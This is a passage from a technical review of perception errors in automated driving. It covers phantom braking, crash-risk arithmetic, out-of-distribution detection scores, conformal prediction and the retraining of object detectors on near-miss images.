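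The Hyundai problem was less clearly a hallucination. NTD describes the system as activating "prematurely", which might mean that the camera detected a real vehicle and the software braked too early. Hyundai's engineers should know which it was, because they reproduced the problem during their investigation. The distinction affects the repair, though it makes no difference to someone in the car behind. A phantom object calls for a better detector or a cross-check with another sensor, while braking too early may need only a better distance estimate or a different threshold.

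A full stop on a motorway can be fatal. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry struck it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the driver. Shortly after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a large pickup hit it from behind, also killing the driver.

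*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reported the Arizona case and its similarity to the one in Florida. In both cases, Tesla's reports to the regulator list a driver-assistance system as verified engaged and the car's speed as zero. Tesla blacked out the description of events, the software version and the field on the operating area as confidential business information.

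A phantom object could explain both stops, but so could an unresponsive driver, a mechanical or electrical failure, or a planning error. The public records don't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in the federal filings, which had the same redaction problem. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, not that it caused the crash, let alone that it hallucinated.

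These deaths should still influence how engineers rank perception errors. Whatever made the two cars stop, the deaths show how dangerous it can be for a car to stand still in fast traffic at night. An error that could make a car stop like this deserves a high priority, even if no one has yet linked that error to a death.

### Ranking errors by speed, duration and following traffic

The danger of a phantom object depends mainly on what the car does in response and who is behind it. A simple calculation can provide a first ranking. Suppose the car slows by Δv over a time T and then holds its new speed. The driver behind reacts after r seconds and brakes at a rate b until the speeds match. The distance between the two vehicles shrinks by

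gap lost = Δv × r + Δv²/(2b) − Δv × T/2

The first two terms are the extra distance the following vehicle covers while its driver reacts and then brakes. The last term is smaller for sudden braking, because a car covers less distance when it slows suddenly. The formula applies if the following driver doesn't finish slowing before the car in front does.

The table is for a speed of 110 km/h, with the following driver one second (about 31 metres) behind. That driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

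| Response to the phantom | Gap lost | Outcome for a driver one second behind |
|---|---|---|
| Slows by 10 mph in 1 second | 6 m | 24 m left |
| Slows by 20 mph in 3 seconds | 7 m | 24 m left |
| Slows by 20 mph in 1 second | 16 m | 15 m left |
| Brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² | 46 m | Collision at a relative speed of about 32 km/h |

This agrees fairly well with the road records. The slowdowns in the Tesla inquiry close only part of a one-second gap, so a crash would require the following driver to be very close or inattentive. A hard stop closes more than the whole gap. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the following driver avoids a collision only if the gap in seconds is longer than their reaction time.

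Heavy vehicles make this worse. If a lorry behind the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the gap lost in a full stop rises from 46 to about 85 metres, or 2.8 seconds of driving. Cummings also worries about driverless lorries, and told Land Line that one braking hard for a phantom at motorway speed could jackknife.

A phantom that lasts longer can slow the car more and expose it to more approaching drivers. One that disappears after half a second may cause only a small drop in speed, if the car releases the brakes at once. One that persists can keep the car stationary, and every approaching driver then has to notice the car. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane, one arrives every six seconds on average, so a one-minute stop exposes the car to about ten of them, unless the first few warn or block the others. At 110 km/h, the driver in this example needs about 124 metres to stop. A driver who recognises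 the stationary car only from 100 metres away and cannot steer round it will hit it at about 60 km/h.

The same approach works for missed objects, using the object ahead instead of the vehicle behind. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h was 28 metres from a pedestrian and needed 16 metres to brake to a stop. If the perception system misses the pedestrian for half a second, the car can still stop in time, provided the rest of the system responds quickly. If braking begins only after 1.5 seconds, the car has 7 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 37 km/h. Missing an object for a few frames may therefore be harmless at 60 metres but fatal at 20, so we can't tell harmless misses from fatal ones by the share of missed frames alone.

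To rank errors from these results, engineers can multiply how often each error occurs by the chance that someone is close enough for a collision, then weight the result by the likely injuries. Suppose shadows make a car slow by 20 mph over three seconds once every 1,000 miles, and one time in 10,000 someone is following closely enough to hit it. That gives one crash per 10 million miles. Suppose a reflection causes a full stop once every 100,000 miles, but one time in five someone is following within 1.5 seconds. That gives one crash per 500,000 miles, so the reflection ranks far higher although it is 100 times rarer.

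All four inputs in this example are invented, and real ones would vary with the road, the time of day and the weather. In a rush-hour queue, another vehicle is likely to be close behind, but speeds are low. On a motorway at 3 am, few vehicles are close behind, but a stationary car is harder to see. The calculation should therefore be done separately for each type of road and time of day. Simulation can replace the simple formula where drivers might swerve or several vehicles might collide.

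A manufacturer can estimate how often phantom stops happen by searching its logs for every hard slowdown and checking the video for a reason. If the cars have rear sensors, these can also record how close the vehicle behind was. The estimate would include the many phantom stops with nobody behind the car, which never lead to crash reports.

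## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

An out-of-distribution (OoD) detector can score how unfamiliar an image, a lidar point or a detected object is, and trigger a warning before the car's planner acts on a doubtful object. Engineers can also search the logs for phantom stops after a drive, but that is too late to prevent them. A blocked camera usually triggers a separate alert, which a later section covers.

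An OoD detector flags unfamiliar inputs, which a perception model may still handle correctly. For example, the detector might flag a van with strange paintwork that the model has labelled correctly, but give no warning when the model misses an ordinary pedestrian.

### Scores from the model's own output

The simplest method flags an object as unfamiliar if its highest softmax class probability, max p(k), is below a threshold. It needs no extra training and adds almost no computing time, because the model has already calculated the probabilities. It misses unknown objects that score highly for a known class, such as the sofa that was given a 99.1% probability of being a car.

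Uncertainty-based detection also flags familiar objects that are hard to classify. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary test photographs that fit several class labels with photographs of classes outside the training data. Uncertainty-based methods reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a random unknown image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, and guessing would give 0.5. On the road, a pickup that could be labeled a car or a truck might cause the same kind of false alarm.

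The energy score uses information that softmax discards. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula as

E = −T × log[exp(s(1)/T) + exp(s(2)/T) + … + exp(s(K)/T)]

Here s(k) is the score for class k, and T is a temperature, often set to 1. A higher energy means a less familiar input. Suppose one object gets the scores 6, 1 and 0, and another gets 16, 11 and 10. The scores differ by the same amounts, so softmax gives both objects 99.1% for the first class. But the logarithm of the summed exponentials is about 6 for the first object and 16 for the second, so their energies are about −6 and −16. If familiar cars usually have energies near −16, a threshold of −10 flags the first object and accepts the second.

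*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) has a similar example with real images. A familiar and an unfamiliar image had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

The energy score takes as little compute as the softmax method, but it misses unknown objects with large class scores. In the earlier example of an input moving away from the training data, the class scores grew from 6, 1 and 0 to 12, 2 and 0, so the more distant input would look more familiar by its energy score.

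### Distances between features

Other methods use the features that the network computes just before the class scores. If z is an object's list of features, the Mahalanobis method calculates

D(z) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))

where μ(c) is the average feature list for class c, and Σ describes how much the features normally vary, alone and together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an object differs from the class average by 5 in each. The first feature adds 25 to D and the second adds only 0.25, because a difference of 5 is normal for it.

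Engineers calculate the averages and Σ once from the training data, so the car does only a small calculation for each object. The method assumes that each class forms a single cluster. If lorries form one cluster when seen from the front and another when seen from the side, their average lies between the two, and an unfamiliar object that also falls between them could look familiar.

The nearest-neighbour method avoids this assumption. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its score as the distance from the object's features to the k-th closest training example. The car must store the training examples, and a million of them with 256 four-byte features each take up about 1 gigabyte. Comparing an object with all of them requires 256 million multiplications unless an index shortens the search. A single odd training example can make similar odd objects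 look familiar if k is 1, but a k of 50 may cause the method to flag a legitimate class as unfamiliar if it has only 30 examples.

In a master's thesis on out-of-distribution monitoring, written with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) tested a feature distance on a camera detector in simulation. Detection tended to get worse as the distance grew, and unrelated pictures of animals stood out clearly. The animal pictures were an easy test, because a picture with no road in it differs from the training data much more than a picture of a sofa on a motorway does.

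Both distance methods miss an unknown object if its features overlap with those of a known class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis method could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not had to learn features that separate dogs from cats. In a test with larger networks, using only the most relevant features improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unknown objects, and features chosen to detect one kind of unknown object made the method worse at detecting others.

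### Reconstruction error and disagreement

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. After training on familiar images, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the original pixels x(i) and the rebuilt pixels x̂(i):

R = Σ [x(i) − x̂(i)]²

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by an autoencoder's reconstruction error requires running a second network on each frame. A sofa that covers 1% of the image may hardly change the total error, so engineers should also calculate the error for smaller regions. The method also misses strange objects that the autoencoder rebuilds well. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the familiar data, and that adding a Mahalanobis distance can help.

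A related approach estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues show why even a perfect estimate may not be enough. Suppose a measurement averages 0 on familiar inputs and 2 on unfamiliar ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same low probability. Yet compared with familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs produce +2 about seven times as often and −2 about 400 times less often.

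A further method compares the outputs of several models trained for the same task:

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. If one model gives 99% for "car" and another gives 99% for "truck", their average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the difference of 0.92 bits is the disagreement score. If both models give 50% for each class, the score is zero. The score can separate an object that the models classify differently from one that is ambiguous.

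The main drawback of using several models is computing time. Taylor and colleagues measured 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame for a large camera detector on a laptop. Running five such models in turn would take about 0.8 seconds, nearly all the time available before full braking in the earlier pedestrian example. A car's computer should be faster and could run the models in parallel, but it would still need about five times the computing capacity required for one model. Monte Carlo dropout runs one model several times with random parts switched off, which saves training and memory but not running time. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, consider both methods too computationally demanding for many real-time detectors.

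Disagreement between models doesn't reveal errors they all make. If none of them was trained on sofas, they may all label a sofa "car". More data can make this worse. In an experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a method that represents uncertainty about the model's weights became worse at detecting unknown classes as the training set of familiar classes grew.

### FPR95 and the number of false alarms

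Every score needs a threshold. An engineer can score 1,000 familiar objects that the model did not train on and set the threshold so that 950 pass. FPR95 is the share of OoD objects that also pass. "Positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is an unknown object that the check fails to flag.

Suppose a car makes a million detections, of which 100 are OoD, and FPR95 is 30%. The filter catches 70 of the 100. It also rejects 5% of the 999,900 familiar objects, which is about 50,000. Only 70 of the roughly 50,065 alarms, or 0.14%, are correct. At 20 detections per frame and ten frames per second, a million detections take about 83 minutes, and the filter raises about ten false alarms every second.

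For half of its alarms to be right, a filter that catches 70 OoD objects could wrongly reject only 70 familiar ones, or 0.007% of all familiar objects. A threshold that strict would normally catch fewer than 70 OoD objects, and FPR95 does not show how many fewer. It is more useful to set a tolerable number of false alarms per hour, then measure how many unknown objects the detector catches.

Some papers, such as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. Under that definition, an FPR95 of 30% in the example would mean 95 anomalies caught and about 300,000 false alarms. A detector that guesses at random scores about 95% under both definitions, so the numbers alone may not show which one a table uses.

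Counting single frames can also be misleading, because one strange object produces a run of alarms. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events instead. It tests monitors that predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision, rather than whether an input is unfamiliar, but the trade-off between detections and false alarms is similar. The best monitor caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. Either false alarm rate would be unacceptable if every alarm caused hard braking.

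Combining several frames can remove many brief alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for dangerous situations on 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving. The monitor wrongly reported danger in 8.29% of frames, or about two and a half minutes. A filter that combined frames over time reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. The recordings contained no dangerous events, so the test could not measure how much the filter would delay a real warning.

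### Recent results on driving data

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, using two versions of a lidar detector. One version divides space into small blocks and the other into vertical columns. In the table, FPR95 is the share of unknown objects accepted, so lower is better.

| Method | FPR95 with blocks | FPR95 with columns |
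|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| Highest class score before softmax | 55.9% | 66.9% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% |
| Classifier trained on artificially resized objects | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% |

ALOOD uses a model trained on images and captions to compute features of sentences such as "This object is a pedestrian", then compares each object's lidar features with them. It flags objects that don't closely match any known class. Engineers can compute the sentence features in advance, so the car doesn't have to run the text model.

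Energy did worst in this test, although it uses information that softmax discards. That information helps only if the detector gives unknown objects lower scores. The classifier trained on resized objects had the lowest FPR95 with one detector but did little better than the highest class score with the other. A team should therefore test an OoD method on its own detector instead of relying on a published ranking.

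Even the better methods had trouble with rare objects. When Kösel and colleagues measured average precision with the unknown objects as the target, the best result was 24.7 out of 100, and the softmax method scored 13.7 and 19.3 with the two detectors. With familiar objects as the target, every method scored over 99, so that figure alone would make them all look almost perfect.

All these methods check objects the detector has already found. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every lidar point, which can reveal an object that the main model has labelled as background. In the paper's example, an ordinary model labels an armchair on the road as road surface. The researchers made artificial obstacles by raising patches of road in the training scans, then trained their model to recognise these as unfamiliar.

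They tested it on STU, a benchmark that includes chairs, buckets and surfboards placed on roads. Average precision for individual points was 61.3, compared with 5.2 for an ensemble of models, 0.95 for the highest class score and 0.11 for Monte Carlo dropout. This is strong evidence that training on artificial obstacles can help. But the new method found only 25.6% of whole objects, about the same as the highest class score (26.1%). The gain for whole objects came from fewer false alarms. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects it reported were real unknown objects, compared with about 1% for the highest class score.

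### What to do with a flagged object

The worst response is to delete a flagged object. If the OoD detector correctly flags a mislabelled sofa and the software removes it from the object list, the planner treats the lane as clear. Deleting flagged objects would also remove 5% of familiar objects at the usual threshold, including real pedestrians.

The flag is a reason to doubt the object's label, but not necessarily its presence. The software should normally keep the object's position and size, change its class to "unknown" and let the planner leave extra room. The prediction step should also allow for movement, since the object could be an animal.

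If nothing else confirms the object, the car can slow down gently while it collects more frames. How long it can wait depends on the distance to the object. At 70 km/h, stopping with firm braking of 6 m/s² takes about 32 metres. If the object is 100 metres away, the car has about 3.5 seconds before it must brake. At 40 metres it has only about 0.4 seconds, less than the half second needed to collect five more frames at ten frames per second. A fixed rule such as "three out of five frames" can therefore be too slow at short range and unnecessarily hasty at long range.

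Slowing down for every alarm would make the car unusable. The earlier example had ten false alarms per second. Even if only 1% of them concerned objects in the car's path, the car would slow down every ten seconds on average. Engineers therefore need a much stricter threshold for changing how the car drives than for logging unusual objects.

Taylor and colleagues propose a way to set such a threshold, although they apply it to all of a detector's boxes rather than only unfamiliar ones. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object, and p the probability that a box contains a real object. Keeping the box costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The car should therefore keep the box if

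p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The rule makes the trade-off explicit but depends on p being correct. In fog, about 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% threshold were real, so the rule would discard more real objects than intended. It also treats all false alarms as equally bad, though a gentle slowdown is much less dangerous than a full stop with a lorry behind.

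### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single answer into a range, or a set of labels, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a detector estimates the distance to pedestrians, and an engineer has 99 test cases with known distances. To be right at least 90% of the time, the engineer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes number

(n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

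where n is the number of cases and α is the permitted error rate, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. If the 90th error is 0.8 metres, the car reports each new distance as its estimate plus or minus 0.8 metres. The guarantee is

P(true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

This method works for any model, however poor, because a worse model gets wider ranges. It also adds almost no computing time. It mainly requires the new case and the test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

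Ries and colleagues applied the method to the four coordinates of bounding boxes in camera images. Allowing a 10% error rate for each coordinate guarantees only that at least 60% of whole boxes are right, because the four error rates can add up to 40%. On three driving datasets, 69% to 75% of whole boxes were right. Guaranteeing 90% would require lowering the allowed error rate to 2.5% per coordinate, which makes the ranges wider.

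One of these tests used a detector trained on one driving dataset and evaluated on another. The results still met the guarantee because the calibration cases also came from the second dataset. The guarantee therefore holds on an unfamiliar kind of road if engineers can calibrate the detector there first.

The guarantee fails when conditions change after calibration. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases are from clear days and 10% are from fog. The ranges might contain the truth 95% of the time in clear weather and 45% in fog, which averages 90%. During an hour of driving in fog, the ranges would then be wrong 55% of the time. As described earlier, Taylor and colleagues' limit on missed objects failed at night for the same reason. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023), an earlier study of image classifiers, also found coverage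 consistently below the target on shifted data.

Calibrating separately for each kind of weather helps, but the car must then recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from camera images alone. They also found that the detector produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects even at the lowest threshold, so no choice of threshold can guarantee fewer misses.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) handles changing conditions by adjusting the ranges as new results arrive, widening them if recent ones were wrong too often. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that such methods provide a guarantee only over the long run, not for each moment. A car could be right for nine hours, wrong for the tenth, and still be right 90% of the time. The method also needs the true answer soon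 after each prediction. A car can soon observe where a pedestrian walked, but it may never receive the correct label for a sofa it labelled "car".

Conformal prediction does not solve the problem of unknown classes either. A label set such as "car or truck" cannot contain the right answer for a sofa if the model has no class for sofas. The calibration cases contain only known classes, so the 90% guarantee does not apply to the sofa.

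### Limits on learning to detect the unknown

Some of these failures are not specific to particular methods. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect OoD inputs reliably, however much training data it has. For example, if a known and an unknown object produce identical measurements, any rule that accepts one must accept the other. Fang and colleagues also note that the conditions behind some of their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

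Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive when the requirement is weakened from uniform to non-uniform learning. Roughly, uniform learning requires one amount of training data to be enough for every possible case, while non-uniform learning lets the amount depend on the case. This is only partly reassuring for a carmaker, because it does not know in advance which unknown objects its cars will meet, and so cannot tell whether it has enough data.

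Li, Lu and colleagues make the stronger practical claim that a classifier trained only on known classes is fundamentally the wrong tool for detecting unknown ones, because its training does not reward learning features that would reveal them. Larger models reduced the problem, but even a very large one trained on internet-scale data had more than 5% error that no method based on its features could avoid.

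Adding examples of unknown objects to the training data has limits too. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly placed bottles and cans in "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about examples from outside its known classes reduced its accuracy on altered images of those classes by more than 10%.

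The lidar results of Li, Xiang and colleagues are the best evidence against too much pessimism. Training on artificial obstacles greatly reduced false alarms, and the score on familiar classes fell only from 52.7 to 52.4. However, that comparison used the benchmark's ordinary scans and does not rule out the loss of accuracy that Li, Lu and colleagues found on altered inputs, so a team should also test such a model in spray and fog. Faults in some test sets, explained in the next section, are a further reason for caution.

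### The detector's place in the safety case

A safety case extends the assurance argument described earlier to the whole system. Hodge and colleagues find uses for OoD detection throughout the system's development. Before training, it can reveal gaps or wrong labels in the data. During testing, it can show where the model has not learned part of the operational design domain (ODD). On the road, it can help check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

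They recommend writing measurable requirements, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Given the alarm-rate example, the requirement should also state how common OOD objects are and how many false alarms per hour the car can tolerate. It should also limit how long detection can take. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times, and even fewer consider the worst case. A detector that averages 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes half a second could warn too late.

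Meeting such a requirement does not prove that the car is safe. Hodge and colleagues criticise studies that treat "in-distribution" as "safe" and "OoD" as "unsafe". Their example is a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, which should work normally under a black ceiling even though its images look unfamiliar. For a car, an unusual cloud matters much less than an unusual object in the lane. The safety case should therefore show what the car would do after each type of missed or false alarm, using the kind of ranking described in the previous section.

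The design of the check also affects how much independent evidence it provides. Hodge and colleagues distinguish checks built into the perception model from separate ones that wrap around it. A built-in check is usually faster, but its performance depends closely on how well the perception model performs. If none of the model's features can be used to tell a sofa from a car, a check that uses only those features cannot tell them apart either. A separate model may avoid this weakness, but it needs more computing and adds another component to test.

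Monitoring must cover both sudden and gradual changes. A single alarm about a sofa calls for an immediate response, while a slow rise in alarms over several months may mean that new vehicle designs have made the training data out of date. Hodge and colleagues say that such a shift can require retraining both the perception model and the OoD detector, and updating the safety case. Changing the perception model alone still changes its features and scores, so engineers must recalculate any class averages, stored examples and thresholds based on them.

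## Retraining and cross-checking an object detector

An OoD filter can only check boxes that the object detector has already drawn. Wu and colleagues retrained the detector to draw fewer wrong boxes. They also found that earlier filters scored poorly partly because of faulty test images.

### Faults in the test images

The usual test needs a set of out-of-distribution (OoD) images with no known classes, and a second set with only known classes for setting the filter's threshold. However, the OoD set turned out to include objects from known classes, and the second set included objects from unknown ones.

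One widely used OoD set has 1,852 images. Wu and colleagues searched it with a model that recognises more than 500 classes and found 220 known objects in 104 images. These objects made up 12.8% of all detections for models trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with 20 everyday classes, and 13.8% for models trained on BDD-100K, a set of driving images.

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on such a test set, and 13 of them are around real cars. The filter rightly accepts all 13 and wrongly accepts 40 of the other 87. Its true error rate is 40/87, or 46%, but the test counts all 53 accepted boxes as errors, so the measured rate is 53%. In the actual test set, the faulty images raised the measured FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD-100K.

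The images used to set the threshold have the opposite fault. About 16.5% of the BDD-100K images and 8.7% of the Pascal VOC images contain at least one object from outside the known classes, such as a camel or a penguin. Suppose an engineer takes 1,000 boxes from these images and sets the threshold to reject the 50 least familiar. If 40 of the boxes contain unknown objects and these are the least familiar, the filter rejects those 40 and only 10 of the 960 familiar ones. It then accepts about 99% of familiar objects instead of the intended 95%, and more unknown objects get through. This fault is worse for a carmaker because it weakens the filter itself, while a bad test set only distorts the reported score. The size of the effect is uncertain because the percentages come from another model's detections and include objects that the tested detector may never have boxed.

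Wu and colleagues also removed unusual examples of known classes, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour filter from 53.8% to 44.7%. This improvement is less convincing than the others because the team used distance to find the unusual birds, and the filter also uses distance. A car will also meet real pedestrians in unusual clothes, so a test without them would be too easy.

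Montoya and colleagues independently found objects from known classes in the same kind of test set, including people, as well as dining tables in pictures where only the cutlery and food were labeled. They also identified a problem that cleaner images would not solve. One detector trained on driving images drew no boxes on 59% of the images in an OoD set. The usual scores use only the boxes, so ignoring an unknown object does not lower a detector's score.

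### Training on near misses

The retraining method uses pictures of objects that resemble a known class without belonging to it. A language model suggests suitable categories for each class, and a person checks them. Wu and colleagues then took about 2,000 pictures in these categories from Caltech 256, a general photo collection. They ran another detector on every picture and discarded any in which it found a known class with a score of at least 0.25, because a car left in one of the pictures would teach the detector being retrained to ignore cars.

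The team trained the detector for 20 rounds on its original images and the new ones together. The new pictures have no marked objects, so training treats everything in them as background. The classification part of the training loss, which the detector learns to reduce, is

total loss = loss on original images + λ × loss on near-miss images

where λ sets how much the near misses count. Any confident box on a near-miss picture increases the loss. The detector itself keeps the same size and speed.

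The team tested three detector designs on two new sets of 1,000 images each. One set contained objects similar to the known classes, and the other contained very different objects or plain backgrounds. The table shows the total number of boxes across both sets. The filter is a nearest-neighbour check like the one in the previous section, and added only 0.3 milliseconds.

| Detector and training data | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Both | Reduction with both |
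|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, BDD-100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
| YOLOv10, Pascal VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD-100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR, BDD-100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
| RT-DETR, Pascal VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

The 91% reduction for YOLO on BDD-100K came from retraining and the filter together, although the study's abstract attributes it to retraining. Retraining alone achieved 84%, compared with 46% for the filter alone. The counts for YOLO include every box with a score of at least 0.25, so some of these "hallucinations" were weak detections that a planner might have ignored.

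Some of the removed boxes contained no object, so removing them was a clear improvement. The original detector sometimes drew a "bird" box in response to green leaves in the background, apparently because many birds in its training images were in trees. Training it on pictures with leaves but no bird teaches it that leaves alone don't indicate a bird.

### The cost in normal accuracy

Retraining lowered YOLO's mean average precision on BDD-100K by about one point, from roughly 26 out of 100. The score for small objects barely changed, but it started below 3, so it could not have fallen far. The filter's false alarms are a separate drawback.

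Retraining on pictures that are more similar to the known classes removes more false boxes but lowers accuracy more. In one comparison, using the categories with names closest in meaning to the known classes left 203 false boxes on the two test sets, and the mean average precision was 24.6. Using the least close categories left 334 false boxes, with a mean average precision of 25.2.

The results for Faster R-CNN show why an average score can be misleading. The detector has a "background" class, and Wu and colleagues made it discard any region where background scored highest. Even before retraining, this rule raised the share of correct boxes on BDD-100K from 61% to 76% but lowered the share of labelled objects found from 72% to 64%. The detector missed about 77 more objects in every 1,000, yet mean average precision fell only from 26.4 to 25.2. Most of the discarded boxes were wrong, but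 others were around distant or partly hidden vehicles.

### When the unknown object is an obstacle

In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues took a detector that often labelled horses as pedestrians and retrained it on about 100 pictures of horses, treated as background. On about 900 other horse pictures, the number of false pedestrian detections fell from over 1,000 to about 300.

This is a good result if the aim is to stop the detector inventing pedestrians, but retraining can also turn a hallucination into a missed object, which may be much more dangerous. On a country road, a car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian will at least brake. If the retrained detector draws no box around the horse, a planner that relies on the object list will drive on.

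The box counts cannot show how often this happens, because they do not separate boxes around real objects from boxes around leaves. They are strong evidence that retraining reduces false labels, but weak evidence that it makes a car safer. A better test would record whether each unknown object got a known label, the label "unknown" or no box, as in the earlier results from Montoya and colleagues. Retraining would probably lower the share labelled "unknown", since it leaves the filter fewer boxes to check.

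A detector can reasonably treat something as background if it can't obstruct the car, like a shadow or a person in an advertisement. It can also reasonably treat a horse as background if another part of the system will stop the car for anything solid. Before releasing a retrained detector, engineers should therefore test the whole system with real, unfamiliar obstacles and check that it still responds to each one.

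### Detectors that output "unknown object"

Another option is to keep the box and change its label. Developers could use the near-miss pictures to train the detector to recognize a class called "unknown object", but someone would first have to draw boxes around the objects in each picture. The background method is appealing largely because it avoids this work.

Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, found a cheaper way to add such an output. They left an existing detector unchanged and trained a small second model to estimate whether each of its boxes contains any object. The second model uses the detector's confidence, the size and position of the box, and a number calculated from the box's features:

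sum of the features' absolute values ÷ number of features above zero

For example, the features 4, 2, 0 and 0 give 6/2 = 3, while 2, 2, 1 and 1 give 6/4 = 1.5. A few strong features tend to indicate an object, even an unknown one. If a box has low confidence for every known class but the second model gives it a high objectness score, the system outputs "unknown". Training took about a minute on roughly 400 images.

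On 890 everyday photographs with 1,853 unknown objects, the best version of the new system found 39.2% of the unknown objects, while four rival detectors found between 9.6% and 37.6%. It gave a known label to 308 unknown objects, compared with 881 for the next best detector. This recall figure is averaged over several requirements for how tightly the box must fit, so some of the objects counted as missed probably had a rough box that would still be useful to a car. But a driverless car would need much higher recall from its only safeguard. The special feature number contributed little by itself, since recall without it was 37.4%.

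Incomplete labels affected this test too. An earlier version of the dataset, with nearly the same images, had labels for only 433 unknown objects, and the same system scored 48.1% on it.

In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to driving. They inserted about 670 computer-generated objects, such as cupboards, guitars and alligators, into real recordings from Waymo cars. The models had to outline each unknown object in the camera images. The best model scored 43.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false objects.

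Most models that accept text prompts did far worse, with overall scores of 1 or less for unknown objects. Several of these models first discard any region they don't assign to one of their training classes, so the prompt "debris" has no region left to match. One model trained on captions avoided this and scored 30.9, but it scored 7.7 when "unknown object" was its only prompt for unfamiliar things. Anyone using such a model in a car would have to test the wording of its prompts as carefully as the network.

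The inserted objects also became harder to detect as the team made them more realistic. One model's score for unknown objects fell from 38.4 to 24.3 after the team corrected the lighting, colours and the way real objects hide inserted ones. The model may have been detecting signs of editing, so tests with crudely pasted objects could overstate how well a model detects unknown objects.

### Occupancy without classes

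A class-free occupancy map, such as the occupancy grid in the first section, marks obstacles without classifying them. A sofa and a horse both count as obstacles, so the map is a good safeguard for a detector that treats unknown objects as background.

The map has to come from measurements that do not depend on the detector's classes. Some newer systems predict a three-dimensional map from camera images and give each small cube a class. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, found that these systems tend to assign unknown objects to known classes. Their check for unfamiliar cubes had an AUROC of 65.5% on one set of altered street scenes, 47.9% on another, and 65.4% on real recordings with unusual objects. Guessing would give 50%.

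*ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) later showed that such models often assign unknown objects to rare classes, for example by labelling clothing as a cyclist. Improving how the model represents rare classes raised one detection score by 19.3 points. A planner could also ignore the class and use only whether a cube is occupied. However, a network has to infer occupancy from the camera image too, and it may leave an unfamiliar object out of the map.

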